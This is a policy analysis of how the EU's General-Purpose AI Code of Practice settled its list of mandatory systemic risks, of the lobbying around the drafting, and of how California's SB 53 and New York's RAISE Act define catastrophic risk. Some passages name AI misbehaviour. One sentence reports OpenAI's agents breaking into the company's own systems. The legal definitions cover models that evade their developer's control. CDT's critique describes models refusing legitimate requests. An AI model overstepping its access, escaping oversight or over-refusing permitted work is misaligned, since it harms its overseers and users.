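The criteria came with the second draft, which the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) dates to 19 December 2024. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the experts had considered the legal definition and also whether a harm would be fast, cascading, irreversible or out of proportion to the number of people causing it. Three further considerations were practical:

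- whether major international frameworks recognise the risk;
- whether a developer can assess it;
- whether developers, scientists or others have already shown that aspects of it can be assessed.

Speed and irreversibility are also among the Frontier Model Forum's criteria, under which a slow harm such as discrimination does not qualify. The European experts treated them as factors to weigh and kept discrimination on the mandatory list, but narrowed it to discrimination arising from a model's own tendencies, which left out deliberate misuse. They folded automated AI research into a category called "loss of human oversight" and rewrote persuasion as "large-scale, harmful manipulation", without the word "disinformation". They put abuse imagery and privacy on a second list of risks that signatories would have to consider but could decide not to treat as systemic.

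The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, moved discrimination to the optional list too. The experts said they had focused the mandatory list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called the removed risks serious, but thought other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws dealt with them better. Companies had lobbied over the discrimination category, and several legislators who had negotiated the Act wrote to protest the change. The experts also dropped the practical criteria from the third draft, saying these might change and might depend on each signatory's circumstances.

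The final text of July 2025 kept the same four mandatory risks. In this table, "optional" means that the text mentions the risk but lets developers decide whether it is a systemic risk for their models.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| CBRN | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
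| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory, own category | Mandatory, within loss of human oversight | Mandatory, within loss of control | Mandatory, within loss of control |
| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Disinformation | Mandatory, within manipulation | Not named; manipulation covers organised campaigns | Optional, as "false content" | Optional, as "false content" |
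| Illegal discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |
| Sexual abuse imagery | Absent; open question | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Privacy | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Absent | Optional |

The definition of harmful manipulation also changed a good deal, although the category did not move in the table. In March 2025, it meant distorting people's behaviour so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, with significant harm on a large scale. By July it also covered distorting people's beliefs, and the experts noted that such manipulation could undermine democratic processes. The July wording could cover a disinformation campaign that uses a model to target voters one by one, but it would not cover a model that merely repeats falsehoods, because the definition requires a strategic effort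 to mislead.

### How the final list works

The final text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, calls the four mandatory categories "specified systemic risks". Every signatory must assess these and also search for other systemic risks in three steps.

The developer starts by listing possible risks under five headings taken from the Act: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on many examples, including non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment, concentration of power and abuse imagery. It must also consider incidents and near misses, research that is not specific to one model, and any communications from the AI Office or its scientific panel. It then analyses the nature and sources of each possible risk and, finally, identifies which of them its model poses.

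The second step decides most cases, because a systemic risk must have three essential characteristics, all taken from the Act's definition. For example, agencies in several countries might use one model to summarise people's employment histories and recommend who should receive unemployment benefits, and the model might treat one ethnic group worse. The impact is large and it spreads from the model to every agency. But two developers following the procedure in good faith could still reach opposite results, because they could disagree about whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. One could argue that much weaker software has discriminated in the same way, and the other that no agency would have given a whole case file to a weaker model.

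If the developer identifies discrimination as a risk, it must analyse it much like cyber offence. If it does not, it must still record the key decisions in its assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. This duty is firmer than in March, when a signatory had to assess other risks only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose them.

The search also addresses a weakness in companies' own frameworks, which had almost no process for finding unknown risks. For every risk they identify, signatories must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. CSET judged that the chapter as a whole goes "far beyond current industry practices".

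### The objection that developers chose the categories

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) objected to the list in detail a month after the first draft. Many of the models on its platform come from small developers, so the company had an interest in how heavy the duties would be. It had also taken part in the drafting process and published its comments.

The paper began with a gap in the first draft's mandatory list, which had almost nothing on failures in ordinary commercial use. It argued that these would be the main source of systemic harm, as immature models were deployed everywhere and failed without anyone intending harm. It compared this to the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a security company's faulty update disabled computers around the world, and warned that people could lose access to essential services.

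Hugging Face then assessed the six categories. It considered CBRN a remote concern and thought manipulation depended too much on context to evaluate by looking at a model alone. In its view, loss of control had no clear definition or threat model, and automated AI research was at best a factor that might increase other risks. It found the harms from cyber offence and discrimination more specifically described, but doubted that developers could link either to measurable features of a model outside a particular use.

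According to the company, the experts picked these categories because several large developers had already published safety frameworks on the same topics and would more readily accept a code that covered those topics. The company objected to relying on categories "chosen, framed, operationalized, and measured by a few developers" without outside scrutiny or scientific consensus, and it described three drawbacks of doing so.

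People outside the industry would have to work harder to have their concerns recognised, because the discussion would start from somebody else's list. Small developers would struggle to comply because they rely on methods that researchers share openly, and few exist for risks without an agreed scientific basis. Large companies can pay staff to produce their own evaluations. Without explicit mechanisms of harm or falsifiable claims, people with different priorities would also have nothing definite to argue about. If a developer says that its model might contribute to loss of control, and nobody has said what would count as evidence against this, a critic can only say that it sounds unlikely.

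The company proposed to organise the list by the mechanism that produces the harm:

| Mechanism | Example | Research that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate deployment in critical settings | Errors in AI-written code cause a global outage | Formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets its specification |
| Information security problems that come with scale | Models that hold personal data make large privacy breaches more likely | Ways of curating training data with less personal information |
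| Drastic scaling up of abuse | Hackers sift terabytes of data for leaked secrets and exploitable flaws | Benchmarks that measure a model's useful and hostile uses together |

Independent parties would lead the research, perhaps under the AI Office's scientific panel. Developers would supply early and reliable information about their models and apply the findings to their own products. Hugging Face expected this to avoid duplicated work. It also thought broad decisions about training data and deployment usually matter more for risk than small gains on a benchmark.

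The proposal has the advantage that developers or researchers could act on each mechanism, but it is less firmly grounded in evidence than it looks. AI did not cause the CrowdStrike outage, so a similar outage from AI-written code was also a forecast in 2024, although one based on a more familiar kind of accident. The three mechanisms also do not obviously cover a model that resists its operators or one that teaches a single person to make a pathogen. A list based on them would have excluded those risks even though no one had shown they were unfounded.

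The claim about where the categories came from is partly right. The first draft was not copied from company frameworks, because it included discrimination. But the experts then removed discrimination, and METR later found that most companies choose their risks from the four that remained. The second draft's practical criteria also favoured risks that someone, possibly a developer, had already learned to assess. This does not prove that the companies supplied the list, and companies may have taken some risks from the Code, since Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework two months after the Code came out.

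In *EU AI Act* (2025), a response to the third draft, Hugging Face now accepted cyber offence as a concrete and measurable risk but still rejected the other three mandatory risks. The company described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard, a judgement that looks weaker since OpenAI's agents broke into its own systems in 2026. It also pointed out that the draft let developers decide what "harmful" and "manipulation" mean, although their commercial interests may conflict with public health. It suggested at least moving these three risks to the optional list until the Code's first review, which would have let large developers keep studying them without requiring anyone to do so.

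### Should evidenced harms come first?

CDT Europe, a Brussels civil society group that works on human rights in technology policy, objected to the order of priorities in the first draft. It accepted that a list should reflect both the likelihood and severity of a harm, but thought the experts had weighed the two implicitly and badly. Cyber offence and CBRN came first, although the group saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger from existing technology. Discrimination came last, despite a good deal of research on bias in existing models, including in hiring. Privacy and sexual abuse imagery were missing from the mandatory list, even though people were already using models to make such images.

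The group argued that developers concentrate on the risks a code names, so inviting them to consider other risks does little if they have already spent a limited budget on the named ones. It therefore asked the experts to weigh probability and severity explicitly, and either to order the list from the least to the most speculative risk or to make clear that the order meant nothing. It also wanted the list to include abuse imagery, privacy infringements and mass surveillance.

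It also called for a broader discrimination category. The term "large-scale" might lead a developer to neglect discrimination against a small minority, the kind of group that anti-discrimination law exists to protect. The term "illegal" was too narrow because courts had not yet worked out how the law applies to AI models.

CDT Europe also distrusted loosely defined risks because of their effect on free expression. A developer that is unsure what a risk covers may make its model refuse legitimate requests. For example, every political campaign tries to persuade people, and vaccine research can resemble weapons research. This objection applies however likely the risks are. The group acknowledged that it also applies to abuse imagery, because careless filters could block sex education.

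The experts met few of these requests. They listed abuse imagery as an optional risk, alongside privacy, and kept the words "large-scale" and "illegal". Three months later, the whole discrimination category became optional.

### How well the replies hold up

One reply to both critics is that a severe harm can deserve attention even if it is improbable. The experts' first draft said that measures should be stricter for "uncertain risks of severe harm", and the final text invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. The strength of this argument depends on how improbable the harm is. If an engineered pathogen that would kill a million people has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring each year, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If the chance is one in 100 million, the expected toll is one death every hundred years. The lists gave no estimates for any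 category, so a reader cannot tell which categories resemble the first case and which the second. The reply shows that evidenced harms need not always rank first, but it does not meet CDT Europe's request for an explicit weighing.

The experts themselves justified removing discrimination by citing the legal definition, which was a stronger argument. It is hard to call a risk "specific" to the capabilities of the strongest models if weak models pose it too. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputes this reading. The definition mentions the models' reach, and under the Act systemic risk grows with both capability and reach. A model that thousands of businesses build on can spread an old kind of bias much further than any earlier software. CDT also finds it odd that the definition would exclude a harm that Recital 110 gives as an example.

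CDT also cites research that found larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. This is good evidence that at least one form of discrimination can grow with capability. But the final text treats growth with capability as only a "contributing" characteristic of a systemic risk, while being specific to high-impact capabilities is essential, so a developer could accept the research and still leave discrimination out of the systemic risks it identifies.

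The experts may not have applied the definition evenly. Fraud and propaganda also happened without advanced AI, and Hugging Face saw no convincing evidence that the most capable models played a major part in online misinformation. The experts kept manipulation on the list by limiting it to strategic efforts that stronger models might make more effective. They could have tried something similar with discrimination, for instance by limiting it to decisions that people hand over only to highly capable models.

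CDT examined each of the laws that the experts expected to cover the missing risks. Most of the AI Act's duties on fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, and the business that builds a system usually cannot repair a bias in the underlying model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeepers" and requires no assessment of fundamental rights. EU data protection law does apply to many models, but regulators decide case by case. These gaps are strong evidence against the claim that other laws deal with the risks better, at least for harms that originate in the model. CDT overstated one detail when it wrote that the third draft omitted environmental risks altogether, because they were on the optional list.

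The Act's history also suggests that the categories did not come solely from the companies. Recital 110 names CBRN, cyber and control risks, and the law was in force before the experts began drafting the Code. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, argue that the Code mainly gives legal weight to norms that had already formed internationally, in the G7's Hiroshima Process, in British and American guidance and in the commitments that companies made at Seoul. Their argument explains why the four risks are on the list, but not why discrimination, disinformation and privacy are off it, since Recital 110 names those too. The Seoul commitments also came from the companies, so international norms and developers' priorities are not entirely separate sources.

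The Code also needed developers willing to sign it, because it is voluntary and would have done little if the leading companies had refused. Hugging Face recognised this when it described the appeal of familiar categories. The need for signatures is a sensible reason to keep the list short, but it is not evidence about which risks are greatest. It also gives companies influence over the list, even if they draft none of it. That influence is limited, because a developer that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it has.

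The experts who chaired the drafting published a statement with the final text. They wrote that they had faced "challenging legal constraints" but believed the safety chapter to be "the best framework of its kind in the world". The statement gives no reason for making only these four risks mandatory. The experts wrote that they had assumed throughout that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

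That assumption was the experts' main answer to the worry about small developers, and it is a weak answer unless the European Commission acts on it. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Soder and Prović counted about 33 models above this threshold in July 2025. Several models can come from one company, so this count does not directly contradict the experts' figure, but in their own statement the experts mention estimates of hundreds of such models within a few years and ask the Commission to adjust the rules. Hugging Face added that small teams were increasingly reaching state-of-the-art performance by building on open models. Under the final text, small companies can use simplified reporting and may get help from the AI Office, but they must assess the same four risks.

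The complaint about falsifiability had more effect on the Code's method than on its list. A signatory must set measurable tiers for the four risks and tell the AI Office under what conditions its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. The European Commission's third draft gave an example of a tier for cyber offence, in which a model fully automates attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation at no more than the cost of human experts. An evaluator can test whether a model has reached such a tier. The signatory must also give independent evaluators free access to its most capable released model and may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings. However, only a revision of the Code can remove a category from the list.

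### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties behind the list began to apply on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith and help them comply. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the rules with fines since 2 August 2026, according to its questions and answers on the Code. Companies with models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

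The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, as Soder and Prović report, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The AI Office can also demand information, interview staff and, in extreme cases, call for a model's removal from the market. When a company has signed the Code, the Office focuses on whether the company follows it. A company that opts out of the safety chapter loses this simpler way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

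Enforcement makes the difference between mandatory and optional risks more important. If a signatory fails to assess its model for cyber offence, the breach is clear from the Code's text. If it leaves out discrimination, the AI Office has to argue that the signatory searched for risks badly or misjudged what it found, and the signatory can reply that discrimination is not specific to high-impact capabilities. In March 2025, CDT warned that under the third draft, outside assessors would examine only the risks the developer had selected and would not be required to look for omissions.

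OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the company's own policy does not track. This is the clearest public sign that the list affects what companies cover. Outsiders can see much less of what happens between a company and the regulator. Signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. A company could therefore identify a fifth risk, or wrongly dismiss one, without the public learning of it.

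The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by summer 2027. The third draft also proposed emergency updates for an imminent threat of large-scale, irreversible harm. It noted that signatories would have to sign any update, so a developer that dislikes a new risk category may be able to decline it and follow the Act's general duties instead.

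## Who had access to the drafters of the European Code

The thirteen experts who wrote the European Code decided which risks it would make mandatory, so it matters who could speak to them and when. They had put themselves forward, and the AI Office made them chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance.

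In July 2024 the European Commission invited model developers, other businesses, civil society groups, rightsholders, academics and independent experts to apply to take part. Nearly 1,000 participants attended the online opening session on 30 September. By the end, the Commission counted more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

### Two ways to reach the drafters

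Each working group was to meet online three times. Participants could comment at the meetings or in writing within two weeks, according to the European Commission's page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* says that each group had about 300 people and that only ten, chosen in advance, could speak at a meeting. The rest could answer polls, submit questions through an online form or fill in a questionnaire.

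Developers could do all of this and also had their own workshops with the chairs in every drafting round. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. In the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice drafting* (2024), the AI Office promised to send "high-level" minutes to all participants. The workshops ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so a charity could not have learned which company had asked for what, even from complete minutes.

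The AI Act provides some basis for unequal treatment. Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite developers and national authorities "to participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academia and other parties "may support the process". Under the same article, the AI Office should also aim for a code that takes due account of everyone's interests, including those of affected people, but the article contains no guidance on how to do this when one group has a closer relationship with the drafters.

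### What the campaigners found

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation of the process on 30 April 2025. Both campaign against corporate lobbying, and Corporate Europe Observatory says its purpose is to expose and challenge corporations' privileged access to EU policymaking. They interviewed insiders, several of them anonymous, and obtained confidential lobbying papers.

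According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. Nearly half of the companies on a reported list of invitees to the developers' workshops were American. These fifteen included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The list also included European developers such as Mistral AI.

Hugging Face was also on the list. It had complained that a few developers had chosen the Code's risk categories, yet it had a kind of access to the drafters that most other critics lacked. So the developers at these workshops did not all want the same thing.

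The other 350 or so organisations had to submit questions beforehand through Slido, an online tool where audiences vote for questions. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular, although sources told the investigators that it sometimes sidestepped controversial ones. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom of expression group, described meetings with no chat function, where participants could react to a speaker only with emojis. Voting favours questions that many people share, so a specialist's unusual but important objection could easily miss the top ten.

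Participants also struggled to find allies. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants but did not receive one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards. Sources said the AI Office had not distributed the promised minutes of the developers' workshops either.

Short deadlines made these problems worse. Some participants had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document to be discussed. The third draft arrived without warning on 11 March 2025, nearly a month late, and the working groups were due to meet the following week. Many civil society groups had only one or two people following the whole process.

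Participants had longer to comment in writing on the second draft. It came out on 19 December 2024, and comments were due by noon on 15 January, nearly four weeks later, although that period included Christmas and New Year. A response from COMMUNIA (2025), an association that promotes the public domain, is timestamped 19:55 on the day comments were due, so the AI Office may not have enforced the deadline strictly.

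Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft had moved discrimination to the optional list. Van der Geest recalled officials telling the groups that only minor changes were still possible. MediaLaws claims that civil society never had a dedicated workshop, but Van der Geest was involved and gives a more specific account. By either account, the developers had met the drafters much earlier, when the list was easier to change.

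The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) supports the investigators' complaints, but it adds little independent confirmation because Council staff were among the people the investigators interviewed. The evidence for separate workshops is much stronger, since the Commission itself announced them.

### The consultants in the middle

The AI Office also hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Insiders said these contractors prepared meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. Thirteen people can hardly give equal attention to 1,600 submissions, so someone who summarises a ten-page objection in two lines can affect whether the drafters take it seriously.

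Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS all had ties to developers. Microsoft had selected Wavestone to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award in 2024 while Wavestone was supporting the AI Office. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies. CEPS's corporate members, which pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and can contribute to its research priorities, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

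Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. He thought it important to know whether the consultants had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. Wavestone declined to say what it did for the AI Office, and the other two did not respond. The investigators did not show that any consultant had altered or suppressed a comment.

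In June 2025 the campaigners announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration by EU institutions. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the Commission's tender terms ruled out conflicting interests that might harm performance of the contract. The Ombudsman had also warned in 2020 about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into a different question, whether the Code exempts developers from keeping energy data that the Act requires (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, 2026).

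### The case for hearing developers separately

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were outnumbered, making up fewer than one in ten of the approved organisations, but many other participants also came from business. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) reports that nearly half the participants came from industry and only 11% from civil society. Google also left out the workshops, where developers did not have to compete with hundreds of others for a turn to speak.

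The Commission rejected the charge of favouritism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet (*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*) that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had engaged "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements, in which it justified the separate workshops, an extra channel for developers, by calling developers the Code's "main addressees".

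Giving developers access to the drafters makes sense when the question is how to carry out a rule. For example, a draft might require outsiders to test a model before release. The developer knows how long it takes to set up secure access to the model and which setups would let someone steal it. If the drafters never hear this, they may write a rule that nobody can follow. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society at all.

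Developers have a weaker claim to special access when the question is which harms belong on the list. The Commission could have given equality bodies and people who have faced discrimination equal access in the first round by holding separate workshops for them alongside the developers' workshops.

Other critics thought that the Commission had let in too many people. In Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), the legal scholar Martin Ebers noted that the Code had no procedural rules comparable to the EU regulation that governs the drafting of European technical standards. He argued that 1,000 participants and a compressed timetable left little room for careful deliberation. He also considered parts of the third draft, including compulsory outside assessment, stricter than the Act allowed. Ebers went too far in claiming that member states had no oversight, because their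 representatives on the AI Board, where every member state has a seat, followed the drafting. But his point about rules is sound, because without them participants could not know what access they were entitled to or challenge a decision to withhold it.

### The letters and American pressure

On 25 March 2025, two weeks after the third draft, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They included Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator for the European Parliament, and a representative of the Spanish presidency, which had negotiated for the member states. They objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary" and wrote that "this was never the intention" of their agreement.

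Their recollection is useful evidence of what the negotiators meant, but it does not determine what the law means, since courts interpret the text that legislators adopted. Benifei and other negotiators met the AI Office on the same day. According to *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025), he said he left hopeful that the drafters would reverse the changes. Marietje Schaake, one of the thirteen experts, replied that they looked forward to engaging with all stakeholders on the final version.

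Sixteen organisations and individuals, including Article 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT Europe, then sent Virkkunen their own letter. They wanted the mandatory list to include discrimination, other fundamental rights risks and sexual abuse imagery. They feared that a developer could otherwise withhold information about these risks from businesses building on its model by saying it had not selected those risks. They acknowledged the chairs' efforts but believed the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up".

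CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, the published text of that letter, also quotes one explanation for the change, citing an explainer by the chairs. The aim was to make compliance "as easy as possible" with a safety framework that "many companies are already using". The signatories replied that only one of the industry frameworks listed in the explainer made a serious attempt to address human rights and child abuse material. If the chairs started from existing company frameworks, companies could affect the list without asking for anything at a workshop.

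The US government also applied pressure. Vice President JD Vance warned European governments in February 2025 that "tightening the screws" on American technology companies would be a terrible mistake. In late April the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving it. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, citing Bloomberg, the Mission called the Code too burdensome and urged a pause in applying the AI Act.

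Developers could also pressure the drafters by refusing to sign. Meta announced in February 2025, five months before the final text, that it would not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argued that some people in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by whether large companies signed it. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, which signed the civil society letter.

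Nemitz and Oueslati also claimed that a few leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. This would be a more serious advantage than the workshops, because those companies could object to particular sentences that others had not seen. But Nemitz and Oueslati did not name the companies or give dates, so the claim is hard to check. The Commission was certainly seeking signatures. Euronews (2025) saw an internal document about a workshop, planned for the week after 27 June, on the final Code and the "benefits of signing".

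### Did the lobbying change the list?

The strongest evidence of influence concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft sent papers to EU member states asking for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. According to the campaigners, who had seen both papers, the two requests were worded identically. The third draft then made this risk optional.

The identical wording is good evidence that the two competitors coordinated, or that both copied from a third party such as a trade association, but it is not evidence that the drafters followed their advice. The drafters based the change on the Act's definition of systemic risk. They may have learned this argument from the companies, but they could also have found it by reading the definition. A government might have raised it on the AI Board, either because of the lobbying papers or because its own lawyers agreed with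 it. And if the drafters wanted more companies to sign, they could have guessed what would please them.

The US Mission's letter came more than a month after the third draft, so it cannot have caused the removal of discrimination as a category. Vance's speech came early enough to have influenced the draft, and Benifei suspected American pressure, but neither he nor the campaigners offered evidence linking the speech to this category.

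Other changes in the third draft also went the way the same companies wanted, which makes it more plausible that their arguments or threats had some effect. The second draft would have required "copyright due diligence" on datasets from third parties. Google and Microsoft objected to the copyright measures, and the third draft asked only for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

An investigator who looks only for requests that succeeded will overestimate companies' influence. Suppose a company asks for fifty changes and the drafters make ten of them. Those ten alone would suggest much more influence over the text than the full list of fifty. Companies did lose some arguments. Hugging Face asked the drafters to make CBRN, manipulation and loss of control optional, but all three stayed mandatory. An insider told the campaigners that the industry had also resisted external evaluation,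 but the final Code requires developers to give independent evaluators access to models.

It is just as hard to prove what effect the critics' letters had. The drafters left discrimination as an optional risk, even though the negotiators had met with the AI Office. But in the July text they strengthened the duty to search for other risks and recognised that manipulation can undermine democratic processes. Both changes brought the Code closer to what the critics had asked for. Crediting Google with the March change because it followed Google's request would also mean crediting the legislators and civil society with the July changes.

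There is strong evidence that developers had better access to the drafters, and suggestive evidence that they used it to get discrimination removed from the list of risks. Even if the unequal access changed nothing, it was a fault in the procedure because those left out could not know which arguments they needed to answer.

### The records that would settle it

*Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), an entry in Germany's lobbying register, lists six papers about the Code that Google sent to German ministries and members of parliament between October 2024 and February 2025. It gives the date, recipients and length of each paper and links to the text. Google sent the economics ministry an 11-page paper on the day of the first developers' workshop, and 102 pages on the day that comments on the second draft were due.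 So Google was also making its case to a government with a seat on the AI Board. The register does not record what the ministries did with the papers.

To trace a change in the Code, one would need similar records from inside the drafting process:

- every written submission, with its author and date;
- minutes of the developers' workshops that attribute requests to companies;
- a log of private meetings, and of who received which version of the text;
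- the experts' working drafts between December and March, with their reasons for each major change;
- declarations of interests from the experts and consultants.

The working drafts would be especially informative because they would show when the experts moved discrimination. If they had already done so before Google and Microsoft made their request, the lobbying papers could not have caused the change. If they had defended the category until a workshop and dropped it the next day, the case for influence would be much stronger. The reasons for the change also matter. A company that persuades drafters with a good legal argument has done nothing improper, but one that gets the same change by threatening not to sign has used its market position.

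Confidentiality has some value because companies may speak more frankly about security weaknesses in private. The AI Office could withhold such details and still publish requests to change the list of risks. *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, praises the process as transparent and inclusive. It also calls for a public report on the drafting, covering which meetings should be open and how to handle lobbying by powerful companies.

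### What the number of participants measures

The process was open to many people, with 1,400 participants by the Commission's count. This openness had some value because it let CDT Europe, Article 19 and the European Writers' Council see drafts before they were final and object publicly. According to Ebers, they would have seen much less under the AI Office's initial plan, which was for officials to draft the Code in private.

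But the figure counts someone who clicked an emoji the same as someone who discussed a paragraph with its author. Another 1,000 participants would have raised it without adding any speaking slots, and would have made each slot harder to get. Better measures would include how much time each group spent with the drafters, how early they met, how often the drafters answered its objections with reasons, and how many staff it could spare. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch organisation critical of corporate power, puts the EU lobbying spending of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than €35 million in 2025. That covers all technology rules, not only the Code, but few charities could spend even a small fraction of it.

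The same imbalance could affect the first review of the Code. According to the European Commission, the signatories already have a standing Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. It has no stated role in revising the list of risks, but it gives companies regular contact with the officials who will run the review. In April 2026, civil society groups were still waiting for the Commission to set up the Advisory Forum, the AI Act's body for outside advice. In Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, they complained that without the forum, contributing often depended on established networks and being close to Brussels.

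## How California and New York wrote catastrophic risk into law

Elected legislators in California and New York voted on the list of risks in their laws, whereas experts appointed by the AI Office chose Europe's mandatory risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require the largest developers to publish plans for managing "catastrophic risk", so legislators had to define the term.

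### More than fifty people or a billion dollars

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

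- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

New York defines catastrophic risk in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* finds that California uses the same definition.

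To fit the definition, a risk must meet a threshold and follow one of the listed routes. If an error in AI-written software blew up a chemical plant and killed 200 people, the accident would not qualify, because the model had not helped with a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control. Hugging Face had warned about this kind of ordinary failure in its comments on the European Code.

California also excludes the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This is a test of marginal risk that leaves competitors' models out of the baseline. The law also excludes lawful federal government activity and does not count a fall in share prices as damage.

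The table compares the laws with the three company frameworks described earlier, leaving out the separate documents that companies write for regulators.

| Kind of harm | California and New York | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Expert-level help | All three |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Expert-level help | Google DeepMind only |
| Cyberattacks | Only without meaningful human oversight | OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
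| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model | Only without meaningful human oversight | No separate category |
| Evading control | Covered | Anthropic and Google DeepMind; OpenAI only studies it |
| Automated AI research | Absent | All three |
| Harmful manipulation | Absent | Google DeepMind only |
| Discrimination, sexual abuse imagery | Absent | Absent |

The legislators departed from the companies most clearly on how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic, overruling a decision that companies had previously made for themselves. If a model carried out a cyberattack by itself and destroyed $2 billion of property, California would count it as a catastrophe, but the damage would be far below the cut-off in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI uses the legislators' lower figures in the framework it wrote for regulators.

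Automated AI research is the most surprising omission, since all three companies track it. SB 53 covers it only indirectly, by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53 by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and twelve colleagues, lists AI that fully automates AI research among the challenges California still has to address.

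### Where the definition came from

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt. His first bill, SB 1047, would have made developers determine whether their models could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, and would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Eight of California's members of Congress called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying that regulation should be based more firmly on evidence about AI systems and their capabilities.

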